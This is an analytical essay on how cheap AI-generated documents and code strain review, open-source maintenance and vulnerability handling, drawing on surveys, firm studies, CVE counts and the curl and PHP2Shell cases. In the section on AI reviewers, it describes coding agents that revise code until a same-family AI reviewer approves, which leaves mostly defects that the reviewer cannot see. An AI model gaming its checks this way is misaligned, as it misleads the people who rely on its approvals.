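Evidence about office documents comes mostly from surveys. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month (Fortune, 2025). Respondents estimated that they lost an average of one hour and 56 minutes per incident, according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With 'Workslop'*. Among those who used AI at work, 18 percent admitted sending workslop, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

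The researchers calculated from these answers a monthly cost of $186 and a yearly loss of over $9 million for a firm of 10,000. The Decoder describes the $186 as applying to every employee, but that would come to about $22 million a year. The two figures fit if the $186 applies only to the 40 percent who receive workslop, which makes the average across all staff about $75 a month.

The estimate relies on respondents' memories of how long they spent and their guesses about which documents came from AI. It also leaves out the time that good AI-written documents save, and it has no baseline for poor memos written without AI. It is good evidence that many employees have been annoyed by a colleague's AI output, but weak evidence about the net cost.

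The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a larger survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Many respondents reported gains in efficiency or innovation, but more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time spent on mundane tasks. Fifty-five percent said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own, so colleagues often can't tell which documents need extra care.

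Researchers have measured the effects on writers more carefully than those on readers. In a randomized experiment cited in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, access to ChatGPT cut the time people took on professional writing tasks by 40 percent and raised graded quality by 18 percent. Graders scored the documents, but no colleague had to use them to make a decision.

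### When the reader asked for it

People who request an analysis for their own use have to read it themselves, so they have reason to stop when another page isn't worth their time. Dick York's spreadsheet of his lease was analysis of this kind. A tenant can now ask an AI to explain a contract, and a ten-person firm can ask for a comparison of its competitors that it couldn't have afforded from a consultant. Cheap analysis probably does the most good in these cases, but they also have the least evidence because the results stay private.

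Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among scientists who probably found writing in English hardest, those with Asian names at Asian institutions. Their gains ranged from 43 percent on arXiv to 89 percent on bioRxiv, compared with 24 to 46 percent for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The team inferred language background from names and workplaces, which is a rough guide. At *Organization Science*, however, teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language fared no better with editors when they used AI. Readers may also have gained from cheaper books, since the AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample cost $7.93 on average, compared with $16.53 for the others.

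### The cost the writer doesn't pay

People who write for others have little reason to consider their readers' time. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about office work, sees a precedent in email and Slack. These tools made messages so easy to send that demand for quick exchanges rose sharply, and he writes that the average knowledge worker is now interrupted once every two minutes. A message that takes a few seconds to send makes each recipient stop, read it and decide what to do.

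Faster writing can leave a firm worse off, as the manager's memo shows. Suppose the memo is worth three hours of the firm's time. When it took six hours to write, the manager would not have bothered. Now that it takes 15 minutes, sending it looks sensible, but the eight colleagues still spend four hours in total reading it, so the firm loses 1.25 hours. The effort of writing used to stop many such memos, though nobody intended it to.

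Newport's example doesn't fit analysis perfectly, because emails often need an answer, while colleagues can leave a report unread. But they still have to look at a report to know they can ignore it, and if they stop looking, they will miss good ones. Newport also doesn't weigh the interruptions against what people gained from faster communication.

### Can AI do the reading?

If AI can write the reports, it can also read them and pass on only what matters. It already helps people find research. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing and Google after Bing added an AI chatbot in 2023. Bing's users opened books 26 percent more often than the comparison with Google predicted, and also read more recent work.

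Jev, named after Jevons, is an AI model that the company TypeSafe sells for quick, structured decisions. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Richard Hill hypothesises that organisations will use much more machine evaluation once it is cheap. A firm might check all its transactions instead of a tenth of them, or judge each proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. Hill has no data on whether this is happening.

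More machine checking could reduce or increase human reading. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 documents a year and its staff read 1,000 of them. The firm then has an AI check every document against several criteria, and staff read only the documents it flags. Assume each criterion flags 2 percent of documents independently of the others. Three criteria would flag about 590 documents, fewer than the staff read before, but twenty would flag about 3,300, more than three times as many.

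The firm could ask more AI models to sort the flagged documents, but the models tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a 2026 study in which nine leading models judged whether one statement followed from another. Their combined verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. If each model misses a fifth of bad documents, nine independent models would all miss a given bad document about once in two million cases, but two would both miss it once in 25. Even a perfect evaluator can't correct for something missing from the text it reads, such as a caveat that an earlier summary dropped.

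More than 30 percent of recent peer reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI use, and *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21 percent of the reviews at a major AI conference. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews had no measurable effect on editors' decisions, and the team thinks editors were probably ignoring them and using their own judgement. If so, the AI reviews saved reviewers time but gave editors more work.

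The models and habits behind these findings are changing quickly, and better evaluators might share fewer mistakes. But Hill expects scarcity to move to other parts of the work, such as choosing the criteria and deciding whether the evidence justifies acting.

Readers' attention limits demand for analysis unless nobody needs to read it. A company could let software approve any refund request that an AI scores above 95 percent and send the rest to staff. Demand for that kind of analysis could grow enormously, because each extra evaluation takes no one's time. Hill worries that whoever sets the threshold also decides which cases a person sees. If the AI gives high scores to a type of request that should be refused, staff won't find out from the cases they receive.

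## Can checking keep up with the volume of code?

Most reports go out unchecked, but code normally needs a colleague's approval. If agents submit changes faster than colleagues can read them, either the changes wait or people approve them after reading less.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the broadest evidence on which of these happens. The two Harvard economists studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project tracker Jira and calendar meetings.

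Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared each adopter's change in output with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted yet or never did. The comparison is fair if output in both groups would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton think it would have, because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That argument would be weaker if a firm hurried its approvals because it had a backlog of work.

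| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small gain, not significant | Small gain, not significant, at most +12% |

All three coding gains from agents were statistically significant, but for assistants, which suggest code as people type or chat, only the gain in commits was. Chen and Stratton counted a task as complete once its code was running in the live product. The 12 percent in the last row is the largest gain consistent with their data, and their best estimate was much closer to zero. They also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, to check whether firms were completing fewer but larger tasks. The average predicted length did not change.

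### The queue for review

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, and either effect can create a bottleneck.

Suppose a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week and spend an hour on each pull request. Agents then raise submissions by 23 percent, to 49 a week, and each takes 10 percent longer to review. Reviewing them all would take 54 hours. In their 40 hours, the reviewers finish 36 pull requests, down from 40 before the team had agents.

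Something like this may have happened to many teams. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes figures from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code after each change. Across 28 million runs, activity rose 59 percent, but activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7 percent for the median team.

The small gain in completed work has other possible explanations besides review. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of the study, suggested that engineers might be spending the time they saved on testing and tidying old code. It also thought cautious companies might be giving AI low-risk repairs instead of important new features. All these explanations could be true at once. If engineers are spending the saved time on testing and tidying, some of the benefit is real but doesn't appear in a count of finished tasks.

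Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total workforce, which they counted from LinkedIn profiles, but only a fall of more than 13.8 percent in its engineers. They therefore could not rule out a cut of one engineer in ten. A firm that completes about as much work as before and has busier reviewers has little reason to hire or fire many people.

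### Nine times as many unreviewed changes

At one software company, output rose much faster than it did at the typical firm. In June 2025 its technology chief asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of its developers until April 2026, when output per active developer reached about twice its earlier level.

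The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, and about half still got an approval with no comment.

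For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. People did more careful reviewing in total, but the share of pull requests it covered fell from 39% to about 21%.

He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that slower harm remains possible. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But a nearly steady share of three times as many pull requests still means almost three times as many reversals, and a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared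 with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers can't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

### Code that somebody has to maintain

Some of those slower harms appear in open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. Hao He also led an earlier study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months.

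Other changes lasted. The team measured code with a static analyser, a program that checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. Warnings rose by 30 percent, and complexity, a score that goes up when code has many nested conditions and loops, rose by 42 percent. Code like this is harder to change safely, and the team's estimates imply that this rise in complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 22 percent.

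That rise in complexity is too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared. The team calculates that complexity would have had to rise by about 300 percent to cancel it. The researchers suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor, and projects that kept adjusting their Cursor settings did keep some of their extra speed. Complexity also grew more in projects that used Cursor heavily, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increase.

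Agents that submit their own pull requests had similar effects in Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*. Projects that had not used an AI editor before made 36 percent more commits and added 77 percent more lines, while projects that already had one gained almost nothing. Complexity rose by 35 percent in the first group and 43 percent in the second. The 43 percent figure is shaky because the comparison group had only 73 projects, and complexity was already higher two months before those projects began using agents.

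The data in both studies end by November 2025, and newer models may write simpler code or clean up old code when asked. Complexity would also matter less if agents did all the maintenance. But agents have to read code before they change it, so tangled code probably slows them down too.

### The people who maintain shared packages

Most programs depend on open-source packages that volunteers or small teams maintain. Users help check these packages by reporting bugs and asking about behaviour that looks wrong. When an AI agent picks the packages, the person who asked for the program may not know which ones it contains, and so may never contact the maintainers.

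Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) present an economic model of the result in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. In their model, a developer pays to build a package, learns how good it is, and shares it if the reward will cover the cost of packaging and maintaining it. The reward, which might be reputation, consulting work or sales of a paid version, depends on how many people use the package directly. AI makes new software cheaper to build but also reduces the number of direct users.

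If people use 70 percent of packages through an AI, then at the model's preferred values the cost of development falls by about 12 percent, while the reward per user and the number of shared packages each fall by 70 percent. Users end up about 36 percent worse off, even though AI makes each remaining package easier to use. To keep as many developers building packages as before, people who use a package through AI would have to bring its maintainers at least 84 percent as much reward as direct users do.

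The best example of the mechanism is Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling websites. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had dropped about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue nearly 80 percent, even though more people than ever were using Tailwind. Maintainers also get new, unrewarded work. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, said that a fifth of the security reports sent to the project in 2025 were worthless AI output, which volunteers had to read before dismissing it.

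Tailwind relied heavily on people reading its documentation, and many projects don't. Koren and colleagues note that large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of the market for open-source services in 2022, and such customers may keep paying however their programmers work. The model also assumes that AI does not reduce the cost of packaging and maintaining a package. In the model, the number of shared packages depends on the reward divided by that cost, so if AI cut the cost by 70 percent along with the reward, the number would not fall. The prediction therefore depends on how much of a maintainer's work AI can do, which the model doesn't include.

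### How many defects get through?

A simple formula combines the effects of writing more code and checking less of it:

escaped defects = code volume × defects per unit × share not caught

Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month with 10 defects per 1,000 lines, and its checks catch 80 percent of them. Agents then quadruple the amount of code and halve the defect rate.

| Case | Lines | Defects written | Share caught | Defects that escape |
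|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Same share caught | 40,000 | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Larger share caught | 40,000 | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Same number caught | 40,000 | 200 | 40% | 120 |

If a team writes four times as much code with half as many defects per line, its defects double from 100 a month to 200. If it still catches 80 percent of them, the number that escape also doubles, from 20 to 40. To keep that number at 20, the team has to catch 90 percent, which means finding 180 defects a month instead of 80. If it can still find only 80, 120 escape, six times as many as before.

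At the typical firm, the problem was much smaller than this until early 2026. If the amount of code rose by Chen and Stratton's figure of 30 percent and the defect rate stayed the same, a team that used to catch 80 percent of defects would need to catch about 85 percent to let through no more than before. At the company whose pull requests tripled, the team would need to catch about 94 percent if each pull request had as many defects as before.

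Researchers know less about whether AI changes the defect rate. In the Cursor study, the growth in warnings came mostly from the growth in code. After He, Miller and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely.

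These pull requests had all passed review, so the comparison combines two terms of the formula, the defect rate and the share of defects not caught. Agents may have written good code, or reviewers may have sent back their bad code. Agents also mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks, on which people make fewer mistakes too. The evidence doesn't support a claim that AI-written code is much buggier, but it also doesn't show the halved defect rate in the example.

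The formula counts defects without weighting them by harm. It counts a misaligned button the same as a security vulnerability, and it includes bugs that harm nobody because the app has no users.

### Automated tests

An automated test runs part of a program with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected answer. Once someone has written a test, running it again takes very little effort, so testing can grow with the volume of code much more easily than human reading can. But a test shows only that the program gives the right answer in the cases it covers. A function that adds two ordinary 32-bit integers has more than 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, too many to try them all.

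According to O'Reilly, 70.8 percent of the builds in CircleCI's data succeeded, a five-year low. Each failure may be a defect that never reached users, but a person or an agent still had to fix it. The success rate also doesn't show how many defects the tests missed.

Tests also can't correct a wrong idea of what the program should do. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist found that one of its calculations made no physical sense. Similarly, if the agent writing the hotel's cancellation feature wrongly assumes that guests get no refund in the last week and bases its tests on that assumption, every test will pass.

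### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on it as a colleague would, usually within minutes. It can flag problems that no test covers, such as a confusing design or a missing safeguard. But its comments can be wrong, and code that gets no comments may still have bugs.

There is little evidence on how well AI reviewers work. At the company that asked for twice the output, all the developers got AI review at about the same time, so the researchers had no group without it for comparison. Ng's *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* describes a trial in which 18 engineers at Jellyfish used an AI reviewer called Bugbot. They submitted more than twice as many pull requests, and Ng reports 39 percent fewer requests for changes and 20 percent fewer bugs per developer.

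Their pull requests were also 82 percent smaller than those of engineers who did not use the tool. Twice as many pull requests of that size would contain well under half as much code, which could explain the fall in bugs without any help from the reviewer. Smaller changes may be a benefit, since people find them easier to check. But the trial was tiny, and Jellyfish sells a product for measuring the effects of AI tools.

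### When the same kind of model writes and reviews

AI reviewers are most useful if they notice mistakes that the author missed. Two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, may misread a request in the same way or lack the same knowledge. In the study that Hill cited, errors overlapped so much that the combined verdicts of nine models were worth about two independent votes.

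Suppose an agent writes code with 200 defects. The reviewing model never finds 15 percent of them because it shares the weaknesses that caused them. Each time it reads the code, it has an 80 percent chance of finding each of the others.

| Checks | Defects that escape |
|---|---|
| One AI review | 64 |
| Two AI reviews | 37 |
| Three AI reviews | 31 |
| Any number of AI reviews | At least 30 |
| Two AI reviews, then a person who finds half of what is left | 18 |

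No matter how many AI reviews the team adds, more defects escape than the 20 that did before it had agents. Adding a human reviewer can bring the total back down to 20, even if that person is a worse reviewer overall than the AI, because people make different mistakes. But the person has to read all 40,000 lines, four times as many as before. A model from another developer might do the same job for less money if its weaknesses are different enough from the first model's.

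The danger grows when an agent keeps revising its code until the AI reviewer approves. Each round removes defects the reviewer can detect, so the remaining defects are increasingly ones it can't. Its final approval is then much weaker evidence that the code is sound than approval on the first review would be. People who check the code afterward may trust it more because the AI reviewer approved it, and so look less carefully for the defects it missed.

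### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests can't. The programmer states in a formal language what the code must do, and a person or a model writes a step-by-step argument that the code always does it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The model that wrote the code can also write the proof, because the checker rejects a false step even if it repeats a mistake in the code.

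Proving software correct used to be far too expensive for most programs. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code, ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so much of this labour could disappear. Ordinary business software is harder to verify, partly because companies rarely have a precise statement of what it should do.

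A proof that a program meets its requirement is only as useful as the requirement. Suppose a sorting program is required only to produce output in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the requirement must also state that the output contains exactly the items in the input. For the hotel, an agent could prove that no guest receives a refund larger than the payment, but that would also be true of a program that refuses every refund.

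The assumptions behind a proof can fail too. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three systems designed to run across several computers, all of which their makers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about parts the proofs did not cover, such as the network, the files on disk and the checking tools.

If an agent also writes the formal requirement, it can misread the hotel's request there as easily as in the code, and the proof will then show only that the code follows the wrong rule. Someone at the hotel has to read the requirement and decide whether it matches what the hotel wants. The requirement is much shorter than the code, but the reader must know how the hotel treats its guests and either understand formal statements or have a plain English translation they can trust.

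## What does more unchecked software mean for security?

When an agent writes a hotel's booking software, a mistake in the refund rule loses the hotel some money, but anyone on the internet can exploit a mistake that lets strangers read every guest's booking. Security researchers call an exploitable flaw a vulnerability, and the harm it does depends on what an attacker can reach through it.

Suppose people build 1,000 new programs with AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious vulnerability. Nine hundred run on their makers' own computers and hold nothing worth stealing, so the 90 or so vulnerable ones will harm nobody. Another 99 each store the records of 500 customers. About ten of these will be vulnerable, exposing about 5,000 people. The last is a package that 2,000 other programs include. It has a 10 percent chance of making them all vulnerable, an average of 200 vulnerable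 programs, about twice the number expected among the other 999.

Most of the new phone apps add little risk because almost nobody uses them, but a program with one user can still be dangerous. If an office manager's script for merging invoices contains the password to the firm's accounts, an attacker who takes over the script can use that password to control the accounts.

### Is AI-written code less secure?

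*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) summarises the early research. In a 2021 study, researchers gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, tasks in which programmers often make dangerous mistakes. About 40 percent of the resulting programs were vulnerable. In another experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

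*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later test in which 45 percent of AI code samples failed, and newer and larger models did no better. The figure matches one that the security company Veracode published in 2025 after testing more than 100 models. The earlier and later tests used different tasks, so the results don't show that AI code got worse. Both sets of tasks invited mistakes, so neither percentage applies to ordinary code.

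Researchers who examine real projects find lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also describes a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files on GitHub that credited an AI. Python files had the highest rate, with 12.1 percent containing a detectable weakness. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), security problems made up only 4.7 percent of the issues that AI-written commits introduced, while 89 percent were "code smells", meaning code that works but is hard to maintain. The 4.7 percent includes insecure coding practices that an attacker might never be able to exploit.

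These figures can't show whether people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically test AI code without comparing it with matched human code, and that Schreiber and Tippe had no human baseline. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared AI code with matched human code and found that the security differences depended on the programming language.

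The 2025 test is the best evidence on whether vulnerabilities become rarer as models improve, and it suggests they had not by then. It doesn't cover the models of late 2026, which are much better at finding vulnerabilities and could probably avoid more of them when asked. But a restaurant owner who asks for a booking tool may never mention security. If the number of vulnerabilities per line hasn't changed, the typical firm's 30 percent increase in code brings 30 percent more vulnerabilities before anyone checks the code.

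### Apps with open databases

In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps that people had made with Lovable, a rival product. They found that 170, about 10 percent, let any visitor read users' information, such as names and email addresses. The apps kept their data in an online database, and in the exposed apps the rules about which records each person could see were missing or too loose. The apps otherwise worked as their owners expected, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

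Palmer's employer competed with Lovable, and the pair scanned apps that Lovable featured on its site, which may not be typical. They also didn't scan apps by professional developers, who sometimes leave databases open too. The scan shows the problem was common in 2025, but not how much AI added to it.

### Twice as many published vulnerabilities

When someone reports a vulnerability in a product that other people use, it usually gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 new entries for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. That is about 300 a day, up from about 130. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the whole year. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* (DefectDojo, 2026) notes that the count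 passed that number with more than three months to go.

A vulnerability entry isn't much use to a company until someone works out which products it affects and how serious it is. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds this analysis to entries in its National Vulnerability Database. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, NIST has moved about 29,000 backlogged entries to a category called "Not Scheduled". Firms that rely on the database will have to analyse those entries themselves or pay someone who has.

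Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Cornelißen cites figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, showing a steady share of 1.4 percent, or 1,363 vulnerabilities so far in 2026. If the share holds while the total doubles, the number that attackers exploit doubles too. Additions to a narrower list of exploited vulnerabilities, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), grew more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, a rise of 45 percent.

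VulnCheck also found that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. If the later figure covers only vulnerabilities published in those six months, it misses those that attackers will first exploit later, which could explain some of the fall.

No organisation can fix 300 vulnerabilities a day, and most use only a few of the affected products. In June 2026 CISA told federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities according to risk. Agencies must consider whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether anyone is already exploiting the vulnerability, whether an attack can be automated and how much control it would give the attacker. They have three days to fix the highest-risk vulnerabilities.

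### More flaws written, or more flaws found?

The CVE list counts flaws that someone found and reported, so it can grow without programmers making more mistakes. Suppose a program has 200 hidden vulnerabilities. Each year researchers find 10 percent of them, which the developers fix, and new code adds 20. The number of reports would then rise if search improved, new code got worse, or both.

| Change | Found in year 1 | Found in year 5 | Found per year in the long run | Hidden in the long run |
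|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Researchers find 20% a year | 40 | 28 | 20 | 100 |
| New code adds 40 a year | 20 | 27 | 40 | 400 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

When researchers get better at finding software flaws, the number found each year doubles at once, then falls as hidden flaws run out. Worse code raises the number slowly, because researchers take years to find the new flaws. The doubling within a single year, 2026, therefore looks much more like the result of better searching. If the number is still this high in several years, new code is probably adding more flaws too.

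Some recently discovered vulnerabilities also predate coding agents. Pixee's *Oracle Quietly Admitted AI Broke Its Patch Calendar* mentions a 27-year-old vulnerability that an AI model found in widely used software.

But the CVE list covers very little of the software that people are now building for themselves. A restaurant's booking tool or a manager's script will almost never get an entry, however many flaws it has. The total could fall back to its old level while millions of private programs stayed vulnerable.

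### 26,000 findings and 202 fixes

AI can also make software safer if people fix the flaws it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's public ledger after five months.

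| Stage | Findings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI reported a possible vulnerability | 26,153 | 100% |
| Anthropic listed it in the ledger | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Maintainers had a report but no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Maintainers had fixed it | 202 | 0.8% |

Anthropic's own dashboard lists 421 fixes, still under 2 percent. The company says human review of each finding is "the rate limiting step". Cheaper searching moves the bottleneck to the people who confirm and fix flaws, much as cheaper code moves it to reviewers.

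The gap of 25,000 probably overstates the number of dangerous holes that are open. Where both the AI and a maintainer had rated a finding, the AI called 91.5 percent high or critical, and maintainers agreed for only 51.3 percent. Anthropic has withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger shows as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data, but the ledger is public and anyone can repeat the count. Delay also wasted some of the checking, since 18 of the flaws had already been fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

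### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that in 2024 researchers found several bugs in it, but nobody fixed them because the researchers thought attackers couldn't use them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which pays people to develop the language. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, which people soon called PHP2Shell.

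Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But the defenders' lead was short. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes.

Attackers tried many times to exploit the PHP2Shell bug, with very little success. The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers that record attacks, lists 209,276 attempts by 28 October in *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Two worked, both from the same address and both against GreyNoise's own decoys. Experts interviewed for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) said most published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands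 and Japan had seen no successful attack by 22 October, though Japanese banks had gone offline.

In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Either the flaws were too awkward to exploit in mass attacks or the rapid response prevented such attacks, and the number of failed attempts fits both explanations. Some victims may also not know yet that someone broke in.

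After the fix was written, each website's owner or hosting company had to install it, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. WordPress, a program that runs a large share of the world's websites, had a similar problem in July. It forced automatic updates to fix a critical flaw, yet millions of sites remained vulnerable, according to Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher had found the flaw.

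Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google reported in November that hackers now use language models to study security patches and work out which flaws they fix. Owners who update late are therefore in more danger after a fix is published than before.

### When the fix breaks the system

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

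Of these outages, only the NSA's has a reported link to hurried patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that repairs after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA described scheduled maintenance, which may be the same thing. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer, before the PHP alert, and said that AI wasn't the cause. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames the outages on decades of underinvestment. The outages are therefore weak evidence of a wider patching crisis, though former security officials said in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime.

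Whether a company should test a security patch before installing it depends partly on how likely an attack is during the delay. Suppose installing the patch today carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 million outage, and five days of testing would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. Testing then saves $15,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $10 million and the chance of one is 0.1 percent a day, waiting five days costs $50,000 on average, so the company should patch at once. If the chance is 0.01 percent a day, waiting costs $5,000 and the company should test first. The two options are equal at 0.03 percent a day.

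This is why it matters so much whether PHP2Shell was hard to exploit, but companies had to choose before anyone knew. They now have to make such choices more often. Pixee reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly releases in May, citing AI-enabled discovery, after an April release with 481 patches. If each round of patching has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage a year is about 4 percent with four rounds and 11 percent with twelve. But smaller, more frequent rounds may break less, and they leave known flaws open for less time.

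### Too many reports to read

Volunteers do much of this repair work. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, complained about worthless AI-generated reports. The reports have since become better and much more numerous, which has made them harder to deal with.

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week, and only a small fraction were valid (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). For several days in October 2026, it received about ten a day (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). If each report takes two hours of work, ten a day would take each of the seven people on the 2025 security team almost three hours a day.

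The best AI-assisted reports have been valuable. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits Aisle with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group has ever found in curl. Aisle's engineers checked what their tools found and contributed several dozen changes to the code.

Unfiltered reports are much less useful. In November an Anthropic service called OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the team sorted them:

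- Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three weren't bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and the fix it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Forty-one of the 45 reports described a real problem, so the team couldn't just delete them, but most were problems that no user had run into. Some came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. The maintainers spent their evenings on reports that the finder had produced with computing time, the same imbalance as with memos and court filings.

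Stenberg can't ignore the minor reports either. If curl refuses to list a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. In response, Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the project has required people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but more than 90 percent of recent submissions were below high severity. The project has also limited each contributor to two open pull requests.

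Even confirmed vulnerability reports create a lot of work after the fix. When curl published 24 vulnerabilities in one October release, Stenberg also had to fix three older versions that people still use, which took 55 patches, according to *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026.

### Who gains?

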